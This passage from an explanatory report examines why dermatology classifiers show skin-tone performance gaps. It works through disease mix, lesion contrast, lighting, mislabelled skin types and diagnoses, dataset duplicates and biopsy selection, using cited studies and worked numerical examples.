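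A learning curve could distinguish these cases. Researchers would train the same network on, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 cancers from each group, with the same diagnoses and enough benign lesions, and plot each group's recall at a fixed specificity against the number of cancers. If the two curves coincide, unequal numbers are enough to explain the gap. If the curve for darker skin stays lower at every point, those images are harder to classify for some other reason, and matching the numbers will not be enough to close the gap.

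## Disease mix, lesion contrast and labelling errors

A network trained on equal numbers of lighter- and darker-skin images may still do worse on darker skin because the cancers there are of different kinds, because lesions stand out less from the skin around them, or because some labels are wrong. These problems affect every network tested on the same images, so any of them could produce similar gaps across several backbones, like those in Bogotá, even without a shortage of darker-skin training images.

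### How disease mix can lower recall

Recall for skin cancer is an average over several diseases, some easier to detect than others. The table uses the cancer counts from Yusunguaira Martínez's thesis on the Bogotá images, where the mix of diseases differed between skin tones. It assumes a classifier that detects each disease equally well on all skin tones.

| | Assumed recall | Lighter: cancers / caught | Darker: cancers / caught |
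|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 95% | 42 / 39.9 | 12 / 11.4 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 90% | 5 / 4.5 | 1 / 0.9 |
| Melanoma | 70% | 4 / 2.8 | 7 / 4.9 |
| All cancers | | 51 / 47.2 (93%) | 20 / 17.2 (86%) |

Recall is 7 points lower on darker skin because the mix of diseases differs, even though recall for each disease is the same across skin tones. The mix of benign lesions can similarly change specificity, and therefore precision.

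Researchers can correct for this by computing recall for each disease and applying the same disease mix to both groups, much as they adjust precision for prevalence. The Stanford results allow a rough correction because Daneshjou and colleagues reported common cancers separately. DeepDerm's recall was 69% on lighter skin and 23% on darker skin. With the lighter group's mix of common and uncommon cancers, its recall on darker skin would have been about 29%, so the mix accounts for only about 7 points of the 46-point gap. For the three dermatologists, the same adjustment raises recall on darker skin from 40% to 58%, which accounts for 18 points of a 44-point gap. Both estimates depend on only 16 common cancers on darker skin.

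### Unfamiliar diseases compared with skin tone

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (September 2026), Kunwor and colleagues investigated whether unfamiliar diseases or skin tone harms classifier performance more. They compared four networks, including a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 35,346 images from HAM10000 and ISIC 2019. DermLIP and MONET are dermatology models trained on skin images paired with text, and DINOv3 was trained on everyday photographs alone. The researchers froze all four networks and trained a logistic regression on each one's internal features, using 70% of the patients and keeping 30% for testing.

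They used DDI, the Stanford photographs, for skin tone and SCIN (Skin Condition Image Network) for unfamiliar diseases. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes SCIN. Google showed advertisements to American adults who were searching for skin problems on their phones and invited them to contribute photographs. It collected 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions in eight months. Less than 5% of the collection shows tumours of any kind, and 89% of contributions show allergic, infectious or inflammatory conditions. More than half of the problems had begun within the previous week.

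The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average recall across all classes. The skin-tone gap is the difference between the best and worst of three skin-tone groups.

| | Cancer-trained ResNet-50 | DermLIP | MONET | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar lesions (8 classes) | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| SCIN (7 classes) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Skin-tone gap on DDI (2 classes) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
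| 95% confidence interval for the gap | 0.03–0.28 | 0.03–0.26 | 0.02–0.20 | 0.05–0.31 |

The ResNet-50's performance fell by 0.41 on unfamiliar conditions, about three times its skin-tone gap. The ResNet-50 performed worst on the lightest skin-tone group, while DINOv3 performed worst on the darkest. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease mix matters more than skin tone.

Their three tests are not directly comparable, however, because random guessing scores 0.125 with eight classes, 0.143 with seven and 0.50 with two. A gap of 0.14 is therefore much larger in the two-class task, where only 0.50 separates guessing from perfection. The researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for this. One way to do so is to divide each difference by the distance between chance and a perfect score:

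| Network | Loss on unfamiliar diseases | Skin-tone gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer-trained ResNet-50 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| DermLIP | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| MONET | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| DINOv3 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

On this scale, the ResNet-50 was the only model in which unfamiliar diseases clearly reduced performance more than skin tone did. In DermLIP and DINOv3, the skin-tone gap was larger.

The skin-tone gaps are unreliable. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, about a quarter of them malignant. If a classifier had 60% recall and 60% specificity in all three groups, chance alone would separate the best and worst groups by about 0.12 on average, which is close to the published gaps of 0.10 to 0.18. None of the confidence intervals includes zero, but this is weak evidence of a real gap because the best score minus the worst can never be negative.

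DDI is only partly matched for disease, although the researchers describe it as matched. Daneshjou and colleagues did not match the middle skin-tone group, and uncommon cancers were far more frequent in the darkest group than in the lightest.

The ResNet-50's large loss may come from the change in image type as well as the change in diseases, because it was trained on dermoscopic images and SCIN consists of phone photographs. Kunwor and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the network failed only because it had no output for the new categories. For each image, they found the ten images with the most similar internal features and counted how many had the same label. On familiar lesions, the ResNet-50's share of matching neighbours was 0.42 above chance. On SCIN, its features barely separated the new conditions, with a share only 0.06 above chance, compared with 0.23 for DermLIP and 0.16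 for DINOv3.

With ten labelled SCIN images per category, DermLIP reached 0.41, MONET 0.39 and the ResNet-50 0.19. The choice of network therefore mattered a good deal once the diseases changed, though the four networks differ in design, size and training at once.

### Errors in a Californian teledermatology system

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, reached a similar conclusion with a larger system, which takes up to six photographs and 25 items of patient information and ranks 419 possible conditions. They tested it on about 2,250 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area, and counted an answer as correct if the system's top three conditions included the leading diagnosis of a panel of dermatologists.

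The system was right in 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients. In a regression analysis, errors were associated with several categories of condition, but not with age, sex or Fitzpatrick type. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of conditions in the training data, accuracy rose to 84% and 79%.

The result for Fitzpatrick type is weak evidence that skin tone made no difference. Only 63 cases had skin of type V or VI, and 536 had no recorded type, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy gap between types V–VI and types I–II only if the gap was at least about 16 percentage points. The system also received Fitzpatrick type as an input and could adjust its answers to it, which an image-only classifier cannot do directly.

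The evidence on disease mix is stronger, because the researchers changed the mix and measured the effect. They retrained the system with some of the Stanford cases and tested it on the others. Adding randomly chosen cases raised accuracy on clinicians' photographs from 73% to 74%, while adding cases chosen to favour conditions scarce in the original training data raised it to 84%.

### What this means for cancer detection

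Neither study measured how many cancers a classifier misses. SCIN's categories mostly distinguish kinds of rash, and a classifier can confuse eczema with ringworm without misjudging whether a lesion is malignant. The Californian test counted a melanoma as correctly identified if the classifier listed it third, even if the first two suggestions were harmless.

This problem can still affect cancer classifiers, because they are also used on diseases missing from their training images. HAM10000, for example, lacks invasive squamous cell carcinoma and the harmless dermatosis papulosa nigra, both of which matter more on darker skin. A network trained on HAM10000 has to classify each of these lesions as benign or malignant based on the training images that the lesion most resembles. Missing the carcinomas would lower recall on darker skin, while flagging the harmless growths as malignant would lower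 specificity and precision without changing recall.

Developers collecting more images of darker skin should therefore choose them by diagnosis as well as skin tone. A thousand photographs of ordinary moles on darker skin would do little to help a network recognize squamous cell carcinoma if it had never trained on an image of one.

### Low contrast between lesion and skin

Many lesions are brown, so they stand out less on brown skin. A mole with a lightness of 35 on a scale from 0 to 100 would differ by 30 from skin with a lightness of 65, but by only 10 from skin with a lightness of 45. Lesions on darker skin may themselves be darker, which would restore some of the difference. Where the difference stays small, a network has less information about the lesion's edge and colour pattern, both of which help to distinguish a melanoma from a mole.

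*Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (March 2026) tested how contrast affects lesion segmentation. The researchers trained two convolutional networks with ResNet-50 backbones (UNET and DeepLabV3) and a vision transformer (DINOv2) on HAM10000 and on a 2017 ISIC collection.

They measured contrast by computing the individual typology angle (ITA) of every pixel in the lesion and in the surrounding skin, then comparing the two sets with the Wasserstein distance. For two sets of equal size, this means sorting each from darkest to lightest, pairing the pixels in order and averaging the differences. Unlike a comparison of two average colours, this method accounts for uneven colour within the lesion.

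Overall skin tone was only weakly related to segmentation quality, with correlations below 0.2 on most measures. Contrast was more closely related, as these rank correlations for HAM10000 show:

| | UNET | DeepLabV3 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all pixels classified correctly | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Share of lesion pixels found | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Overlap of predicted and true outlines | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
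| Share of lesion pixels found, melanoma only | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

All three networks did worse at low contrast, so a test set in which darker skin comes with lower contrast could produce a gap between skin tones in all of them. But the correlation between contrast and the share of lesion pixels found was clearly weaker for DINOv2 than for UNET, so network design seems to affect how much low contrast hurts performance. The correlation between contrast and overlap, the usual measure of segmentation quality, was modest for all three.

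These results provide little evidence about darker skin, because a correlation with skin tone will be weak if skin tone hardly varies in the images. The study also measured lesion outlines rather than diagnoses. A poor outline directly affects classification when a program first crops the image to the lesion, but a network that classifies the whole image, such as a standard ResNet-50, may depend less on the exact edge.

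People also find low-contrast lesions difficult. In *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation*, Stothers et al. (2025) had three assistants outline diseased skin in 754 photographs and a dermatologist correct every outline, and they single out low-contrast lesions on darker skin as difficult cases. If human outlines are less accurate on darker skin, a network trained on them learns from worse examples there, and its test score drops when its output differs from an incorrect outline.

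### Camera, lighting and body site

A camera with automatic exposure brightens a picture filled with dark skin and darkens one filled with light skin. Flash, room lighting and the camera's colour processing change the picture further. A dermatoscope's built-in lamp reduces these differences but does not remove them.

Benčević, Šojo and Galić (2025), in *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, measured how lighting affects ITA using 10,000 computer-generated dermoscopic images in which the amount of skin pigment was known exactly. They tested three ways of computing ITA under 18 kinds of lighting. Pigment alone explained 39% to 50% of the variation in ITA, and pigment and lighting together explained 68% to 72%. The same skin can therefore have quite different ITA values under different lighting.

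Such differences create a skin-tone gap only if they are unevenly spread between the groups. This happens easily when the images of lighter and darker skin come from different places, as they do in Sheng and colleagues' comparison of ten backbones. Ktena and colleagues note that diseases, patients and imaging methods may all differ between dermatology collections. Errors caused by a hospital's camera may then appear to be caused by its patients' skin tone.

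Rikhye and colleagues found no appreciable difference between camera models in the Californian test, but they knew the camera model for only about a tenth of the photographs. Errors were associated with images that contained a lot of clothing or background, while accuracy did not depend significantly on body site. Their list of sites combined hands with palms and omitted soles, so the study cannot show how well the system works on acral skin.

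That matters because most melanomas in darker skin are acral. Skin on the palms and soles is thick, ridged and paler than skin elsewhere on the body. Dermatologists judge pigmented spots there partly by whether the colour follows the ridges or the furrows, a pattern that moles on the back or arms do not have. A network trained mostly on other body sites has had few examples to learn it from. Lower recall for these melanomas would appear as a skin-tone gap, even if the network did equally badly on the soles of lighter-skinned patients.

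Comparing the two groups within each body site would show whether this is happening, but it would require far more acral melanomas on lighter skin than most collections contain.

### How far human and automatic skin-tone labels agree

Measuring a skin-tone gap requires a person or a program to sort patients into groups. *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of assigning Fitzpatrick types to 460 photographs. Three dermatologists labelled the photographs, crowds of online workers did so under two sets of rules, and a program converted ITA to Fitzpatrick type. The crowds agreed with the dermatologists about as well as the dermatologists agreed with one another. The program's labels agreed significantly less with those of the dermatologists.

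The crowds were less reliable on the about 9% of Fitzpatrick17k images where crowd members disagreed strongly. On a sample of these images, the crowds' labels could differ significantly from the dermatologists'.

Human labels of skin tone are also approximate. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators who rated face photographs on a ten-tone scale agreed exactly 38.8% of the time and to within one step 88% of the time. For SCIN, Ward and colleagues had one annotator in the United States and one in India rate the same images on a ten-tone scale, and the two produced different distributions of ratings. Contributors' self-reported Fitzpatrick types also differed from dermatologists' estimates for many images. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) cites a study in which raters disagreed about the same photograph and automatic measurements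 varied between photographs of the same person.

A one-step disagreement between annotators matters little unless it crosses the boundary between the lighter and darker groups. For example, if one annotator labels someone type III and another labels them type IV, the second label moves that person into the darker group.

ITA has further problems on HAM10000. In *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*, Kalb and colleagues compared four ITA methods from earlier studies and found that they often disagreed about which images showed dark skin. One cause was how the arctangent in the ITA formula was calculated when b is negative, as it is in slightly blue images. For skin with a lightness of 70 and b of −5, the ordinary arctangent gives an ITA of −76°, which counts as the darkest type, while a version that keeps track of the signs gives 104°, which counts as the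 lightest. Changing only this step moved about 22% of the images into the lightest type.

After that correction, two of the methods agreed in classifying about 99% of the images as skin type III or lighter and only eight of the 10,015 as types IV to VI. A dermatologist who examined those eight judged that they probably showed skin of type III or lighter in poor light. HAM10000 may therefore contain even less dark skin than the 5% that Morales-Forero and colleagues estimated.

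The choice of method also changed the apparent direction of the gap. Kalb and colleagues trained one MobileNetV2 and sorted the same predictions by three sets of skin-tone labels:

| Source of the skin-tone labels | Pattern in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| ITA of all healthy skin in the image | fell from type I to type IV |
| ITA of the lightest patch near the edge | lowest for types I and VI |
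| The same patch, with the corrected arctangent | lowest for type I, generally higher for darker types |

Depending on the labels, a researcher could conclude that the network was worse on darker skin or on lighter skin. *CAMEO* tried to use ITA for the same purpose and abandoned it. On inspection, many of the images that ITA had sorted as dark were dark because of shadows, hair, the lesion itself or faults in the picture.

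Better software can reduce such errors but not remove the underlying difficulty. On the computer-generated images, where the right answer was known, Benčević and colleagues found that ITA methods assigned Fitzpatrick types with a balanced accuracy of only 27% to 29%, against 17% for guessing. Many of the errors were between neighbouring types. A neural network reached 72%, but it was trained on images from the same generator, and nobody has shown that it works on real patients.

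### How wrong skin-tone labels shrink a gap

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cancers, 950 on lighter skin and 50 on darker skin. A classifier catches 90% of the cancers on lighter skin and 70% of those on darker skin, so the true recall gap is 20 points. Now suppose that 5% of the skin-tone labels are wrong in each group:

| | Labelled lighter | Labelled darker |
|---|---|---|
| Truly lighter | 902.5 | 47.5 |
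| Truly darker | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Cancers caught | 814 | 76 |
| Measured recall | 90% | 80% |

The measured gap is 10 points, half the true one. An error rate of 5% sounds harmless, but lighter skin is so much more common in this set that its few errors make up half of the group labelled darker. In general:

measured gap = true gap × (share of the "lighter" group that is truly lighter + share of the "darker" group that is truly darker − 1)

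Here the bracket is 0.997 + 0.5 − 1, or about 0.5, so a study with unreliable labels and very few darker-skinned patients could easily find almost no gap when a large one exists. Kinyanjui and colleagues relied on ITA, which is another reason for caution about the flat results they reported on HAM10000.

The formula assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to how hard a lesion is to classify. If shadows make a program label light skin as dark and also make the lesion harder to diagnose, the errors could create a gap where none exists. Conversely, an annotator who sees only a pale sole in a photograph may label a darker-skinned patient as lighter, which would move a difficult melanoma out of the darker group and make recall there look better than it is.

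### Wrong diagnoses and duplicates in Fitzpatrick17k

Diagnosis labels can be wrong too. In *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) audited the 16,577 atlas photographs in Fitzpatrick17k. No biopsy or other test confirms the diagnoses in this collection. Its creators had two dermatologists check 504 images, and the dermatologists judged 69% to be clearly diagnostic of the labelled condition and 3.4% to be mislabelled.

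The auditors used software to compare every pair of images and found 1,425 pairs that were almost identical. A reviewer confirmed that 98% of these were duplicates, often with a different crop, resolution or flash setting. The labels of the two copies should match, but frequently they did not:

| Near-identical pairs with | Pairs | Share of 1,425 |
|---|---|---|
| Different Fitzpatrick types | 803 | 56% |
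| Fitzpatrick types more than one step apart | 199 | 14% |
| Different diagnoses | 93 | 7% |

Some copies of the same image had skin type labels four types apart. The collection also included pictures of plants, animals and X-rays. The auditors removed these, along with surplus duplicates and every group of duplicates with conflicting labels, which left 11,394 images.

Duplicates can inflate test results. The original benchmark also used the same images to choose the best version of each network and to report its accuracy. On the cleaned collection, with a separate test set, accuracy was still higher on darker skin (32% for type V and 22% for type I). Duplicates therefore don't explain why networks trained on Fitzpatrick17k tend to do better on darker skin, so a difference in diseases between skin types is the more likely reason.

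The cleaning could not correct labels on images without duplicates. If those images have errors at a similar rate, many wrong skin types and some wrong diagnoses remain in the cleaned version.

HAM10000 did much better in the same audit. Its 10,015 images show 7,470 lesions, and its records already identify nearly all the lesions that appear more than once. Abhishek and colleagues found only 18 unrecorded pairs.

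### Why wrong diagnoses can affect one group more

Even if wrong diagnoses are equally common in both groups, they can create a recall gap. Recall does not depend directly on prevalence when the diagnoses are correct, but it does when some are wrong. Take the earlier example of a classifier with 90% recall and 70% specificity, tested on 1,000 lesions in each of two groups. Suppose that 3% of the diagnoses in each group are wrong:

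| | 40% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Real cancers labelled malignant | 388 | 97 |
| Benign lesions labelled malignant | 18 | 27 |
| Flagged lesions among these | 355 | 95 |
| Measured recall | 87% | 77% |

In the 10% group, more than a fifth of the lesions labelled as cancer are benign. The classifier correctly identifies most of these as benign, but the test counts them as missed cancers. This creates a measured recall gap of 10 points, even though the classifier's true recall is the same across the groups.

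This could matter in Bogotá, where biopsies confirmed only some of the diagnoses and the darker group had the lower prevalence. ResNet-50 missed 4 of the 19 cancers in that group. If one of those four was really a benign lesion, the model's recall for the group was 83% instead of 79%.

Labelling errors can also vary with skin tone. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a set of labels for visible signs such as redness and scaling in 3,230 Fitzpatrick17k images. Within the same disease, the odds of a redness label were 0.17 times as high on dark skin (types V and VI) as on light skin (types I and II). For example, if annotators marked redness in half of the light-skin photographs of a disease, they would mark it in about 15% of the dark-skin ones. Labels for darker and lighter patches of skin had higher odds on dark skin.

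The researchers trained a ResNet-34 on these labels without skin-type information. On new images it reproduced the pattern, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for redness. They then tried three automatic methods of finding wrong labels, all of which used the trained network. As a reference, they took images where dermatologists' captions mentioned redness but SkinCon had no label for it. All three methods found these images less reliably than a simple rule that used only the name of the disease, probably because the network had learned to make the same omissions as the annotators.

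Li and colleagues could not prove that the missing labels were mistakes, because the dermatologists who wrote the captions had seen the same photographs. The labels also concern redness, not cancer, but diagnoses made from photographs can have the same problem. If doctors tend to call melanomas on darker skin harmless, a network trained on their diagnoses may learn to do the same. When the test diagnoses also come from photographs, some of the cancers the network misses will count as correct answers.

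### Unequal biopsy rates

A biopsy settles the diagnosis only for the lesions that doctors choose to biopsy. Suppose lighter-skinned and darker-skinned patients each have 100 cancers, half obvious and half subtle, and a classifier catches 90% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Its true recall is 70% in both groups. Doctors biopsy every obvious cancer, but only 80% of the subtle ones on lighter skin and 20% on darker skin.

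| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cancers biopsied / caught | 50 / 45 | 50 / 45 |
| Subtle cancers biopsied / caught | 40 / 20 | 10 / 5 |
| Measured recall | 65/90 = 72% | 50/60 = 83% |
| Subtle cancers never biopsied | 10 | 40 |

Measured recall is 11 points higher on darker skin because the test leaves out most of the cancers that are hardest to detect. This effect would hide a real recall gap of the same size in favour of lighter skin.

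The effect on precision depends on how researchers treat the lesions that nobody biopsied. Leaving them out has no further effect. If researchers include them as benign, the classifier's correct flags on the cancers among them count as false alarms, 20 on darker skin and 5 on lighter skin. Precision and specificity would then look worse on darker skin, while recall would look better.

The biopsy rates in this example are invented, but a difference in this direction is plausible. Doctors tend to diagnose melanoma later in Black patients, when it is presumably easier to recognise. Every lesion in DDI had a biopsy, which avoids most wrong diagnoses but leaves out any cancer that no doctor chose to biopsy. To measure recall fairly, researchers would need to follow patients whose lesions looked harmless, or biopsy lesions by the same rule in both groups. Follow-up matters even more if a classifier's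 flags decide who gets a biopsy, because the cancers it misses may otherwise never be counted.
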